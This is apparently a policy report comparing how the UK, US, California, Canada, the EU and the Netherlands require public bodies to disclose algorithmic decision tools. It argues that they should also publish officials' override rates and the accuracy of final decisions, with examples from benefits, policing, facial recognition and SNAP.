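The ATRS became mandatory for government departments in February 2024. The UK government's *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) Mandatory Scope and Exemptions Policy* (2024) extends the requirement to arm's-length bodies, which carry out public functions at some distance from ministers, if they serve or routinely deal with the public. Publishing records is recommended but not required for councils, police forces and other public bodies, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence*.

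A body bound by the policy must publish a record for any tool it is using or piloting that deals directly with the public or significantly influences decisions about them. This can include tools that only score or sort cases. The policy also covers statistical models and other complex algorithms, so it covers more than the Australian statements do.

The difference matters in immigration. A minister said in 2024 that the tool that routes visit visa applications "does not use AI", according to Parallel Parliament's *Visas* (2024). In Australia, a transparency statement might have left the tool out for that reason. The British policy gives the example of a tool that scores how complex a case is and assigns a caseworker accordingly. It covers such a tool if the routing could affect the decision.

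The policy also covers tools that summarise submissions from members of the public for officials who will make decisions, so the Home Office's tool for summarising asylum interviews would need a record. A second asylum tool, which lets staff search policy documents about claimants' home countries through a chat window, would probably need one too. Open Rights Group's *AI in Asylum Decisions* says that this second tool went into full use in July 2025.

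Several of the template's fields relate to whether officials exercise judgement. A body must explain how the tool fits into the decision, how often staff use it, how humans review its output, what training they get and how people can appeal. The UK government's *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard* (2023), the guidance for filling in the template, suggests around 150 words for all of this. A separate field covers the model's performance. The guidance suggests measures such as accuracy and asks for the results of any fairness tests, but lets each body choose the measures that are "most appropriate and useful".

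The guidance includes a worked example about an imaginary council that uses a tool to allocate about 3,000 secondary school places a year. Staff check the allocations and can override them. Under "model performance", the council says it records how many decisions staff override and how many appeals succeed. It gives neither number, although it gives a numerical threshold for its fairness test.

Suppose the council had added that staff changed 60 allocations and parents won 15 appeals. Readers could then work out that staff accepted 98 per cent of the tool's recommendations, and that at least 15 final decisions were wrong by the standard used on appeal. If the council also said how many of those 15 allocations its staff had changed, readers could begin to see whether the mistakes came from the tool or from the overrides. Officials filling in their first record may well copy the example, so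 adding made-up figures like these would be an easy way to encourage them to publish their own.

### What the published records contain

The number of records has grown quickly. There were 59 in May 2025, 53 of them published in the previous 12 months, according to Data in government's *Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government* (2025). GOV.UK's search index has since reached 155 record pages, according to the site's technical page *Document type*. That count can include tools no longer in use, because bodies leave a retired tool's record online and mark it "retired".

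It is harder to say how many tools are missing. The Government Digital Service's *Working in the open* reports that by the end of 2025 departments had published records for all the relevant tools they had identified by March of that year, excluding those of arm's-length bodies. But departments are responsible for identifying their own tools. *Understanding the Role of Algorithm Registers in AI Governance* (2026), which compares the British and Chinese registers, notes that nobody formally reviews the British records and no regulator enforces the requirement.

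Many of the tools also have no official who can overrule them. The UK government's *Algorithmic transparency records* lists mortgage calculators, a tide predictor and several chatbots, as well as tools that score people for fraud.

Three records show how much the template can reveal about tools that assess people's cases. Two are from the benefits system and one is from policing. Two of the three include accuracy figures. None includes an override rate, though the police tool was not yet in use.

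The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) runs Universal Credit, Britain's main benefit for people of working age. Claimants send it about 2 million online messages a month, and a model flags those that suggest someone may come to harm. DWP's *Urgent Journal Messages* reports that in 2024, 15.3 per cent of the messages the model flagged were urgent (its precision), and that it flagged 79.7 per cent of all urgent messages (its recall). The low precision is defensible because a false flag takes up a little of a case manager's time, while a missed message may come from someone in danger.

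Case managers can remove a flag they think is wrong, but the record omits how often they do. If they removed every wrong flag, they would remove about 85 per cent of all flags. If they removed only 10 per cent, they might be trusting the model too much, or they might be answering the message without bothering to change the flag. Either way, a high acceptance rate would be a bad sign for this tool, and readers can tell because the department published its precision.

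The department also discloses that its reference decisions came from staff who had checked only messages containing certain key words, so some urgent messages without those words count as not urgent. The true precision may therefore be higher than 15.3 per cent. The true recall is probably lower than 79.7 per cent, because such messages don't count as misses when the model fails to flag them.

**Benefit advances.** New Universal Credit claimants can ask for an advance before their first payment. A model picks out requests with a high risk of fraud, and an official decides whether to approve each one. According to DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model*, the official sees no risk score and isn't told that the model made the referral, and the department mixes in randomly chosen requests. This is a strong protection against automation bias, because officials can't easily defer to a model when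 they don't know which requests it picked.

This arrangement also gives the department a fair comparison between the model's referrals and the random ones, as in a blind study. The department reports that the model is "around 3 times more effective" at identifying fraud risk than random selection. If that means officials refuse the model's referrals at three times the rate of random ones, the rates could be 6 per cent and 2 per cent, or 60 per cent and 20 per cent. In the first case, officials would approve 94 of every 100 people the model referred. The department must have had both rates to calculate the ratio, but the record gives neither.

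The department also withheld how often it uses the model, what data it trained the model on and how the model works, citing an exemption in the Freedom of Information Act. The campaign group Big Brother Watch says in *Secretive DWP Welfare Algorithms Put Millions’ Rights at Risk* that the model profiled about a million people in a year and is "riddled with algorithmic bias". In a separate fairness assessment, *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), the department found "minimal concerns" about discrimination but said it would retrain the model to reduce some of the disparities.

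According to Civil Service World's *What is the cost of DWP’s UC anti-fraud algorithm?*, the fairness assessment showed that the model was more likely to refer non-UK nationals than UK nationals, and it also considered how often officials then rejected the advance. If officials reject a smaller share of the non-UK nationals they review than of the UK nationals, the model is probably flagging non-UK nationals too readily. If they reject a similar or larger share, the higher referral rate is easier to defend, provided the officials are not biased themselves.

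**Domestic abuse.** British police usually assess the risk of further domestic abuse with a questionnaire called DASH. Hampshire and Thames Valley Police were developing a machine-learning replacement. According to their *DARAT*, DASH put only 46.83 per cent of cases in the right one of three risk levels. An early version of the new tool did 20 percentage points better, so it was right about two-thirds of the time. The comparison is somewhat unfair to DASH, because the developers scored it against definitions of risk they had written for their own tool. It also leaves out the final decisions of officers, who may know things that neither tool takes into account.

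The police expected officers to need stronger evidence to lower the tool's risk level than to raise it. That makes sense if missing a dangerous case is worse than a false alarm, but it would also make acceptance rates differ between high and low scores even if officers trusted both equally. The police planned to check the accuracy of the recommendations after 6 or 12 months and to give officers feedback on how they had acted on them. A later version of the record could include the findings on both. According to the record, police action may change the outcome, and the tool may sway officers who should have used their own discretion. Both problems would make the findings hard to interpret.

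Only two transparency records for police tools existed in 2024, according to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Response* to an information request. The second described West Midlands Police's exploratory analysis of sexual convictions.

### Should the statements say more?

Both governments say they want to increase public trust, and in March 2026 the Government Digital Service evaluated how British records affected it. Trust is an awkward goal for these documents, because a promise that a human makes every final decision could reassure people even if that human never changed what the AI recommended. Pan and colleagues defend the Australian statements on other grounds, arguing that they show who is responsible for AI within an agency and should not be expected to serve as technical audits. That is fair, but somebody still has to publish audit results.

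The governments' first argument for keeping the documents short is that people have to be able to read them. In January 2026 the House of Lords debated an amendment that would have required police forces to use the ATRS. The minister, Lord Katz, replied that the standard's level of technical detail would "risk burying key information in jargon", according to Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2026). He said the standard worked well for departments but was not designed for police forces, and that the government was developing other ways to make police AI transparent.

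The ATRS template already deals with much of this problem by giving the public a separate summary. British research described by the Open Government Partnership, an international body that promotes open government, found that people might not look up the records themselves but wanted specialists to be able to scrutinise them on their behalf. The Australian statements leave out detail but are still hard to read. Their median length is only 498 words, yet Pan and colleagues calculated that a typical one requires college-level reading. A sentence such as "officials changed 4 of every 100 recommendations" would be easier to follow than much of what agencies publish now.

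The burden on agencies is a better argument. The British guidance estimates that a record takes three to five hours to write once the information has been gathered, and the government exempted small bodies that don't deal with the public because writing records would burden them for little benefit. Measuring accuracy can take hundreds of blind reviews, which would be excessive for a tool that sorts incoming post. But calculating an acceptance rate takes very little work if the software already logs what officials do. Publishing figures that an agency has already calculated, such as the two refusal rates behind the DWP's "3 times", would take almost no work.

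Governments also worry about security. The British guidance warns that fraudsters could change their behaviour if they knew how a tool worked, and Lord Katz argued that compulsory disclosure could expose police tactics. Baroness Doocey, who proposed the amendment, objected that a force could currently cite operational necessity and lawfully publish nothing. Her colleague Lord Clement-Jones called the ATRS the "bare minimum" for accountability. Privacy International has urged the Home Office to use the ATRS template for its immigration tools, such as IPIC.

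Security is a stronger reason for withholding some figures than others. A fraudster who knew that a model missed 70 per cent of false claims might be encouraged to submit one, so the DWP may have good reason to withhold that figure. The case for withholding an acceptance rate is weaker, as it was for IPIC. The British guidance advises bodies to be careful mainly with technical design and data, and says that information about how a tool fits into the overall decision may still be safe to release.

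## What do American, Canadian and European registers require?

The United States, Canada, the European Union and the Netherlands have rules on publishing information about government algorithms, but none requires agencies to publish how often their officials override a tool. Canada comes closest to requiring results, because its departments must publish information on how effective their automated systems are.

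### The American federal inventories

Every American federal agency, apart from the Department of Defense and the intelligence agencies, must list its uses of AI each year. It sends the list to the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) and publishes a version on its website. In the latest round, 56 agencies reported 3,611 uses, according to GovExec's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026). They classed 445 of these as "high-impact", nearly half of them at the Department of Veterans Affairs. Only 1,818 uses were in operation or on trial, according to Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026). The lists also cover tools that are in development or recently retired.

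Even the growth in the total is uncertain. OMB reported a rise of 105 per cent over 2024, while Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* gives 69 per cent. The two probably used different totals for 2024. OMB compared the new total of 3,611 uses with 1,757, but FedScoop's *Trump White House issues internal federal guidance on AI reporting* gives 2,133 for a later version of the 2024 list, which would make the rise 69 per cent.

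*Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025), the memorandum known as M-25-21, requires agencies to do more for high-impact tools, those whose output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on people. An agency must test such a tool before using it, assess its impact, monitor its performance, train staff and arrange suitable human oversight. It must also offer affected people a timely human review and let people appeal and give feedback. Someone in the agency who did not help develop the tool must review the impact assessment, which has to explain how the tool should improve on the existing process. The agency may support this explanation with "specific metrics or qualitative analysis", so it can comply without any figures.

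The public sees much less than this. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) lists nine extra questions for high-impact tools in full use, seven of them multiple choice. Agencies report whether they tested the tool before using it, and an agency could truthfully answer yes whether its tool was wrong in 1 per cent of tests or 40 per cent. They also confirm that operators have enough training to interpret and act on the output, but do not have to report what operators then do with it. They must describe the data they used to evaluate the tool, but not what the evaluation found.

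For earlier inventories, OMB asked agencies whether a high-impact tool could act without human intervention and whether it performed worse for some demographic groups. FedScoop reports that OMB dropped both questions in 2025. Readers therefore can't rely on the inventory to find out whether an official makes the decision at all.

Some tools don't appear in the public inventories. OMB lets agencies withhold an AI use if the law exempts it from disclosure, but not merely to avoid embarrassment. The FBI has 139 approved uses, more than double the number in its public inventory, according to FedScoop's *AI use case inventory*. The memorandum's definition of AI also leaves out software that follows only rules written by people, so a federal agency would not have to list a system like Michigan's MiDAS.

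Tools are also hard to follow from one year to the next. Brookings points out that some entries have no unique identifier, and OMB allows agencies to delete the identifiers from their public lists. If the inventories ever included error rates, readers would struggle to tell whether a tool had improved.

The inventories have at least become more complete. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, examined 20 agencies' first inventories and found incomplete or inaccurate data in 15.

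### Who decides that a tool is high-impact?

Agencies classify their own tools. M-25-21 lists purposes they should presume to be high-impact, such as detecting benefit fraud or assessing the risk that a defendant will reoffend, but an official can determine in writing that a particular tool does not meet the definition. Under the memorandum, a tool can be high-impact "whether there is or is not human oversight", which supports Froude's objection to how the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) has used human review.

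Two parts of the government seem to have classified similar tools differently. Under M-25-21, AI used to screen job applicants is presumed to be high-impact, and Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), part of DHS, gave that label to a tool that used GPT-4 to score résumés. But in August 2026 the government's personnel office advised that AI that helps evaluate applicants is probably not high-impact, according to *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (Alder, 2026). A month later an inspector general told the Small Business Administration to classify its high-impact uses better, as Bracken (2026) reports in *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game*.

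An agency had to stop using any high-impact tool that did not meet the requirements by 3 April 2026. The two main exceptions are small, short trials and waivers. An agency's chief AI officer can waive a requirement if it would make the tool less safe or seriously obstruct the agency's work. Agencies must report each waiver to OMB within 30 days and publish a summary of it. The memorandum creates no rights for the public, so a person whose claim an agency refused could not use it to challenge the decision.

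### The dispute over Homeland Security's inventory

DHS's inventory shows how an agency can answer the questions without revealing how well its tools work. In January 2026, DHS listed 51 active uses as high-impact and another 46 as presumed high-impact but exempt, according to FedScoop's *ICE drives AI use case growth within Homeland Security* (2026). It had therefore exempted nearly half of these 97 uses. Tech Policy Press' *DHS AI surveillance arsenal grows as agency defies courts* gives similar figures, 55 and 49, for a list of 238 uses.

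One high-impact tool was Mobile Fortify, a phone app that compares a person's face or fingerprints with government records. ICE agents had used it since May 2025. The January inventory showed that ICE had not finished the impact assessment or the monitoring plans, and had no fail-safe and no way for people to appeal.

DHS posted an update in July, three months after OMB's deadline. It now answered the monitoring question: "Yes, sufficient monitoring protocols have been established." It gave no monitoring results or performance rate, as EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Required Information in DHS AI Inventory; Oversight Questions Remain* (2026) points out. ICE also stated that it does not own, train, test or evaluate the matching models, which another part of DHS runs. ICE may therefore have no accuracy figure of its own, but it could still count how many of the app's matches its agents rejected and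 how many of the matches they accepted identified the wrong person.

Other entries became less informative. The border agency reclassified an identity-checking tool for travellers as exempt, gave no reason and deleted its earlier answers about safeguards, according to FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026). ICE moved a licence-plate reader, in operation since September 2025, back to trial status and removed its answers too. Those answers had all read "in-progress", so their removal hid little, but the tool's new status may exempt it from the safeguards.

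ICE also retired its "Hurricane Score", which it had used since 2019 to rate from one to five how likely a migrant was to abscond. An expert quoted by FedScoop guessed that the score hadn't helped in the way ICE intended. After seven years, ICE could presumably have compared the scores with who absconded, and checked whether officers who departed from a score did better or worse than the score. The inventory doesn't require either comparison.

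On 21 October 2026, Levinson-Waldman and Stafford (2026), in *DHS’s AI Inventory Reveals the Limits of Federal AI Transparency Law*, accused DHS and ICE of failing to meet even the Trump administration's minimal standards. They also argued that the public can't use the inventory to assess the risks and effects of particular systems. GAO had found in February that the January inventory contained the required information, but it checked whether DHS had filled in the fields, and an answer such as "in progress" fills in a field. After GAO's review, DHS missed a deadline and answers were deleted, which supports the accusation that it fell short of the standards. The criticism about risks and effects applies at least as much to OMB, because even a department that answered every question promptly would not have to publish an error rate.

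The Justice Department has the same problem as DHS. In FEDagent's *DOJ Expands AI Use for Law Enforcement*, Patrick Eddington of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, complains that the department's inventory makes it extremely difficult to tell how good its tools are. Sidhu and Merluzzi (2026) argue more broadly in *Governments Are Counting AI Tools. They Should Be Measuring Public Value* that governments should measure results such as wrongful denials instead of counting tools.

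DHS may soon have fewer safeguards to report on, because its updated AI policy lets the chief AI officer waive any requirement in the department's own directive, including bans on particular uses (Wilkinson, 2026, *What's new in Homeland Security's updated AI policy*). OMB's rules on justifying and publishing waivers presumably still apply to the safeguards in M-25-21, but would not cover rules found only in DHS's directive.

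### California's count rises from zero to six

Since 2023, California law has required the state's technology department to report each year on "high-risk" automated systems in state agencies. The definition covers any system that helps or replaces officials in making decisions with legal or similarly significant effects. It is broader than the federal definition because a tool only has to assist the decision.

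For its first report, *High-Risk Automated Decision System* (2025), the California Department of Technology received replies from 198 of 204 agencies, and none reported a high-risk system. According to LAist, people who spoke to the news outlet CalMatters at the time knew of several prominent counterexamples. The department's next report, *High-Risk Automated Decision System Inventory* (2026), listed six systems in use. Three assess prisoners and people on parole, two monitor students for cheating, and one looks for fraud in unemployment claims, as MiDAS did in Michigan.

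The law's definition had not changed, and the department surveyed fewer agencies the second time. *California admits using high-risk AI* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the prison and unemployment agencies had both replied to the first survey, and that the new list includes systems that agencies had failed to report then. According to HSJ Chronicle's *California Acknowledges Using High-Risk AI Tools*, the department said that this time it followed up with agencies and asked how they used their tools. That explanation is believable, and it suggests that a survey without such checks can miss every system it was meant to find.

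The new total may still be too low. Six more agencies reported high-risk systems and then withdrew the reports. The department advised them, but each agency made its own decision. In these discussions the department asked whether staff used a tool's output for an immediate decision or as part of "a more comprehensive review process". That question could lead agencies to leave out tools whose output an official reviews, even though the law covers systems that only assist. Some withdrawals were probably right. For example, one of the tools analysed legislation for the finance department, which is not a decision about a person.

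The 2026 report has a heading for accuracy, but the prison service's entries for its two risk tools describe checks without giving their results. One tool, COMPAS, uses a 74-question interview to suggest rehabilitation programmes. Staff can override its suggestions, which the prison service presents as a protection against bias and error. The service does not disclose how often staff override COMPAS, or how many overrides merely follow agency policy, as some do in probation work.

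The other tool predicts whether someone will be arrested for a felony within three years of release. The prison service and the University of California, Irvine, check its accuracy by running the algorithm separately and comparing the outputs. This appears to test whether the software calculates scores correctly, not whether the people it rates as dangerous are later arrested. Prisoners with the highest score cannot join two programmes that let prisoners finish their sentences in the community. The prison service says it cannot change an automated score, so a prisoner who disputes a score must appeal to the county that supplied the criminal record.

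An override rate would be most useful for a third system, which recommends either keeping someone on parole or discharging them. With only two options, the prison service could easily count how often parole agents follow the recommendation. It could also check how many of the people agents discharged against the system's advice were later arrested.

California's department has little power over agencies that don't cooperate. After six failed to answer the first survey, it planned an "Executive level outreach".

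### Canada's duty to publish effectiveness

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which the Treasury Board first issued in 2019, binds most federal departments. It applies to software that assists or replaces an official's judgement, including software that follows fixed rules. The directive would therefore have covered a Canadian version of MiDAS, although the American inventories would have omitted such a system.

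Before using such a system, a department must complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment, a questionnaire that places the system at one of four levels according to how seriously it could affect people, and publish the result. At the two higher levels, a human must make the final decision. The questionnaire asks whether staff can override the system and whether the department will log the overrides. A department that answers yes to both should be able to calculate an override rate, but it only has to publish the answers.

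The directive also requires departments to publish information on the "effectiveness and efficiency" of each system in meeting the programme's objectives. If the objective is to pay benefits to the people entitled to them, the most natural measure of effectiveness is the share of final decisions that are correct. But a department could also choose a measure of speed. The immigration department, for example, has promoted its tool for sorting visitor visa applications largely as a way to process them faster. The tool can approve an applicant's eligibility in routine cases, but only officers can refuse applications.

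Faster processing benefits applicants, but it is weak evidence that decisions are accurate. Suppose the tool halves the average waiting time and officers refuse 300 of every 1,000 applications it leaves to them. The department could publish the time saved without checking whether any of the 300 refusals were mistakes. To fix this, the Treasury Board could require departments to report an error rate wherever they can measure one.

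The directive is government policy, not a statute. The Treasury Board handles breaches under its general rules for managing departments, so enforcement relies more on pressure within government than on penalties.

### What the EU's AI Act sends to whom

The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, has the most detailed rules on human review. They apply to "high-risk" systems, which include many tools for assessing benefit claims, asylum applications and criminal suspects. The Act's preamble excludes software that only follows rules written by people. The Act also exempts some tools that only do preparatory work for a decision, unless they profile individuals.

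Most of the information goes to the deployer, the Act's term for an organisation that uses a system. The developer must state the system's accuracy in the instructions for use (Articles 13 and 15). Article 14 also requires the developer to design the system so that its overseers can disregard or reverse its output and stay aware of automation bias, which the Act names explicitly. The deployer must assign this oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and must monitor how the system works in practice.

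None of this requires a deployer to measure whether its staff are biased towards the system. Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to log events automatically, but the logs need not show whether an official followed a recommendation. The Act specifies the contents of logs only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Those logs must identify the people who verified a match, but the Act does not require a count of the matches they rejected.

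Deployers must keep the logs for at least six months, which could be too short to link recommendations to outcomes. If appeals took as long as they do in British asylum cases, an agency that kept its logs for only six months would usually delete the recommendation before learning whether a tribunal agreed with the decision.

Deployers must report serious incidents to regulators, who can also demand the logs. Before a public body first uses a high-risk system, it must also assess the system's effects on fundamental rights. The assessment must cover how humans will oversee the system, and the body must notify the regulator of the results.

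Developers will have to register their high-risk systems in a public database, and public bodies will have to register their use of these systems and add a summary of their fundamental rights assessment. Under the Act as passed in 2024, developers must also upload the instructions for use, which have to state the system's accuracy, so the public should be able to read that figure. It will describe the accuracy of the system on its own, usually as tested by the developer, rather than the accuracy of the decisions officials make with it.

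Entries for police, border and asylum systems go into a part of the database that only the authorities can see, and the developers of these systems do not have to supply the instructions. The public will therefore learn less about these systems than about others, although some of them are among the tools that can do people the most harm.

A company that breaks these rules can be fined up to €15 million or 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Each country decides whether its public bodies can be fined.

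None of these duties applies yet to the tools that public bodies use to assess people. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The earlier date applies to most government decisions, because the later one covers AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

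### The Dutch register

The Netherlands opened a national algorithm register in December 2022, after the childcare benefits scandal. It covers simple algorithms as well as AI. No law specifically requires public bodies to use it, although ministries have committed to registering their most important algorithms. On the standard form, public bodies describe in their own words how staff check a tool's output and how they can change it. The form has no question about how often staff make changes.

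In 2024 the Netherlands Court of Audit, which checks government spending, asked 70 central government organisations about their AI. They reported 433 systems, of which only about 5 per cent were in the register. That figure probably overstates the problem, because some systems were still experiments and others had little effect on the public. But the organisations could evidently list their systems when an auditor asked, so ignorance of what they had does not fully explain the gaps in the register. California's second survey also suggests this, because its extra entries appeared once somebody checked the answers.

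### The regimes compared

The table shows what each regime requires public bodies or developers to make public. Some bodies voluntarily disclose more, and a general duty such as Canada's could lead to the release of figures that the rules do not specifically require.

| Regime | Tool described | Accuracy of the tool given | Override rate given | Accuracy of final decisions given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
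| Australia: transparency statements | No, only types of use | No | No | No |
| United Kingdom: ATRS records | Yes | Yes, but each body chooses the measure | No | No |
| United States: federal inventories | Yes | No, only whether the agency tested the tool | No | No |
| California: high-risk reports | Yes, if the agency accepts that it is high-risk | Checks described; no results for the two prison risk tools | No | No |
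| Canada: directive and impact assessments | Yes | Possibly, as part of "effectiveness" | No, only whether the department will log overrides | Possibly, as part of "effectiveness" |
| European Union: AI Act, mostly from December 2027 | Yes, except for police, border and asylum systems | Yes, through the instructions for use, with the same exceptions | No | No |
| Netherlands: algorithm register | Yes, if the body registers it | No | No | No |

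## Where must public bodies already publish error rates, and what has publication done?

None of the general AI registers requires agencies to publish how often officials override a tool, but several narrower laws and programmes do require error rates. Some cover a single kind of tool, such as facial recognition. The most thorough cover benefit decisions, whether or not software was involved. Very few show how officials responded to a recommendation, and American states have manipulated one of the best-established rates.

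### Face matches and what police did next

In 2020 Washington State passed a law on public bodies' use of facial recognition. Under Washington State Legislature's *Chapter 43.386 RCW Facial Recognition*, an agency must publish an "accountability report" at least 90 days before it starts using such a system, and update it every two years. The report must give information on the system's rate of false matches and explain how the agency will address any independently measured error rate above 1 per cent. According to WaTech's *Facial Recognition*, a state board must post the reports it receives from state agencies.

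The law doesn't forbid an agency to use a system with an error rate above 1 per cent, and it doesn't define "error rate". Suppose police compare a photo of a suspect with 100,000 photos on file. If the system wrongly matches 0.1 per cent of them, each search will return about 100 wrong people. The police could truthfully report an error rate far below 1 per cent, even though almost every match was wrong.

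The law also requires "meaningful human review" of decisions with serious effects. The reviewer must be trained and have the authority to change the decision. An agency doesn't have to report how often reviewers use that authority, though it must keep records good enough for public reporting and audits.

London has no equivalent of the Washington statute, but its main police force publishes more about what officers do. Its cameras scan passers-by and alert officers when a face seems to match someone on a watchlist. For every deployment, Metropolitan Police's *MPS LFR Deployments 2026* (2026) gives the number of alerts, how many were true or false, and whether officers made an arrest, took some other action or took none. Between 6 January and 16 October 2026 there were about 2,880 alerts. Officers made about 1,500 arrests and took no action on about 1,050 alerts, while 17 alerts were confirmed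 as false. (These totals are approximate, because a few rows contain mistakes.)

Most of the 1,050 alerts without action can't have been overrides of the match, because the police had confirmed nearly all the alerts as true. In most of these cases they had the right person and still did nothing further. The log doesn't record why, but some people may have been on the watchlist because of court-imposed conditions and turned out to be obeying them. Big Brother Watch (2025) points out that most of the people flagged in the previous year were not wanted for arrest.

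The Metropolitan Police's annual report for September 2024 to September 2025, *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025), gives a better idea of whether officers catch mistakes. It reports that the system wrongly flagged 10 people. Officers did not stop four of them, spoke to the other six for less than five minutes, and arrested none. So officers caught 40 per cent of the false alerts before making a stop, and all of them before making an arrest. With only 10 cases, the true rate behind the 40 per cent figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 12 to 74 per cent.

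An earlier false match shows why it matters what happens before officers accept a mistake. According to South East Londoner, officers held Shaun Thompson, an anti-knife-crime activist, for 30 minutes, demanded his fingerprints and threatened him with arrest, even though he had shown them several identity documents. In a log that recorded only arrests, this would count as an error that officers had caught. Thompson challenged the force's use of the technology in the High Court and lost.

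BBC News' *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'* reports that eight of the 10 people wrongly flagged were black. The force replied that the sample was very small and the imbalance was not statistically significant. That is a fair reply for one year, but the force could combine false alerts from several years to check whether the imbalance persists. Its deployment log doesn't give the ethnicity of the people flagged.

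These figures depend heavily on the denominator. The force advertises a false alert rate of 0.0003 per cent, which is 10 false alerts among more than three million faces. As a share of alerts, the 17 false ones in 2026 come to about 0.6 per cent. Both rates are low, but the two measures can differ widely. Big Brother Watch's *1 false alert, 0 matches by facial recognition cameras at London stations* (2026) reports that a British Transport Police trial at London railway stations had produced one alert after scanning more than 330,000 faces, and that the alert was false. That is also 0.0003 per cent of faces, but 100 per cent of alerts. Liang's *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial* (2026) reports that the trial had led directly to no arrests by the time it had scanned more than 500,000 faces and cost £320,000.

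Publication let outsiders notice the Metropolitan Police's early failures, which probably put some pressure on the force, but the later decline in mistakes is weak evidence that publication reduced them. South East Londoner calculates that the share of alerts that were false fell from 87.5 per cent in 2020 to 0.56 per cent in 2025. The 2020 figure represents just seven false alerts out of eight, and the software has improved a lot since then.

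### Risk tools in courts and prisons

California regulates the tools that estimate whether a defendant will miss court or reoffend if released before trial. A 2019 law, SB 36, requires each agency that uses one to validate it at least every three years, according to the Judicial Council of California's *Pretrial Release*. Validation means checking the tool's predictions against what defendants did, and looking for bias. Agencies must publish their validation studies. The text of the law, the California Legislature's *California 2019 SB36 Chaptered* (2019), also requires the Judicial Council, which sets policy for the state's courts, to list the agencies that have complied.

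The council also publishes a yearly report on what happened to defendants and on possible bias in their release. The 2023 edition covered only courts in a state-funded pilot, because other courts don't have to supply data on individual defendants (Judicial Council of California, 2024). Two of the pilot counties had switched tools partway through.

Such a report could show how many people judges released at each score. Those figures wouldn't quite give an override rate, because counties attach different recommendations to the same score. Validation is also incomplete, because jailed defendants have no outcome to check.

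That gap is smaller for PATTERN, which estimates whether federal prisoners will reoffend, because nearly all of them are eventually released. A low score can help a prisoner leave earlier. The First Step Act of 2018 requires the Justice Department to validate the tool every year, look for unwarranted disparities and publish the results. The review published in December 2021 found that PATTERN ranked prisoners by risk fairly well but overestimated the risk of reoffending among many black, Hispanic and Asian prisoners. It also disclosed scoring errors that had put some prisoners in the wrong risk category. The department introduced a corrected version in 2022.

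This is one of the clearer cases in which a duty to publish went together with a repair. The duty to test probably mattered more than the publicity, because finding the errors required recalculating the scores. But the reviews test only the scores, so they don't show whether prison staff ever noticed that one was wrong.

### Re-checking a random sample of benefit decisions

The United States has a much older system for measuring the accuracy of final decisions on food assistance. States decide who qualifies for the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP) and how much they receive, and the federal government pays for the benefits. Every month, state reviewers draw a random sample of households that received benefits, check their circumstances and work out what each should have been paid. Federal reviewers then repeat some of these checks.

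The payment error rate is the amount paid wrongly as a share of all benefits. Overpayments and underpayments both count, according to Grocery Dive, and they don't cancel out. If an office paid households about $300 each, but overpaid half of them by $60 and underpaid the other half by $60, its total spending would be right but its error rate would be 20 per cent. Reviewers ignore small errors, which in the 2025 fiscal year meant those of $57 or less.

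The agriculture department, which runs the programme, put the national rate for that year at 10.62 per cent, or $10.1 billion (USDA, 2026). The rate had been 10.93 per cent a year earlier. USDA (2025) warns that the rate does not measure fraud. An error may occur because a claimant misunderstood a form or an official entered the wrong rent.

Unemployment benefits have a similar survey, Benefit Accuracy Measurement. It covers the three largest permanent programmes, using what the Department of Labor calls a statistically valid national sample. The department's *UI Payment Integrity* defines an improper payment as one that the state should not have made or that was for the wrong amount. Miller's *Improper payments rose to $183B in 2025* (2026) puts the latest rate, for the 2025 fiscal year, at 14.9 per cent, or about $5.6 billion. The department's goal for 2026 was 9.9 per cent.

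A state can have a high rate even if its staff are careful. The department notes that states with strict or complicated rules tend to make more improper payments than states with simple ones. If a state requires claimants to document every job application, for example, a payment can be improper because a record is missing.

The survey also samples refused claims (Department of Labor, *Unemployment Insurance Program Letter No. 01-26*, 2025), which is an important advantage over appeal statistics. But the improper payment rate would not have exposed MiDAS's false accusations in Michigan, because an unfounded finding of fraud is not a payment.

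Neither programme reports what an algorithm recommended or whether an official followed it. Adding this would be fairly cheap, because the states already pay to establish the right answer, which is the expensive part. A typical state checks 480 paid unemployment claims a year. If it also recorded its software's recommendation on each claim, and 15 per cent of those recommendations were wrong, it would have 72 wrong recommendations, enough to estimate, to within about 12 percentage points, the share that officials caught.

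### What health insurers now publish

Health insurers in American public programmes must publish figures on how they handle requests from doctors who need permission before treating a patient. They must report what share of requests they approved, refused, and approved after an appeal, and how long decisions took. The rule covers Medicare Advantage plans, the Medicaid programme for people on low incomes, and plans sold on the federal insurance exchange, among others. The first figures, covering 2025, were due by 31 March 2026.

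These rates show what insurers decided, not how often they were wrong, and the share of refusals overturned on appeal is a poor guide to the share that were wrong. Insurers can also combine all kinds of treatment except drugs into one figure. A plan that refuses 2 per cent of 9,000 requests for scans and 50 per cent of 1,000 requests for rehabilitation would report a refusal rate of 6.8 per cent, which would badly mislead a patient who needed rehabilitation about her chances of approval.

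The figures don't distinguish refusals that software suggested from those that a doctor proposed. That distinction is central to WISeR, a Medicare trial that began in six states in January 2026. Technology companies use AI to help decide whether Medicare should cover certain treatments it considers prone to waste, and they earn a share of the money saved. A qualified clinician must make any decision to refuse coverage.

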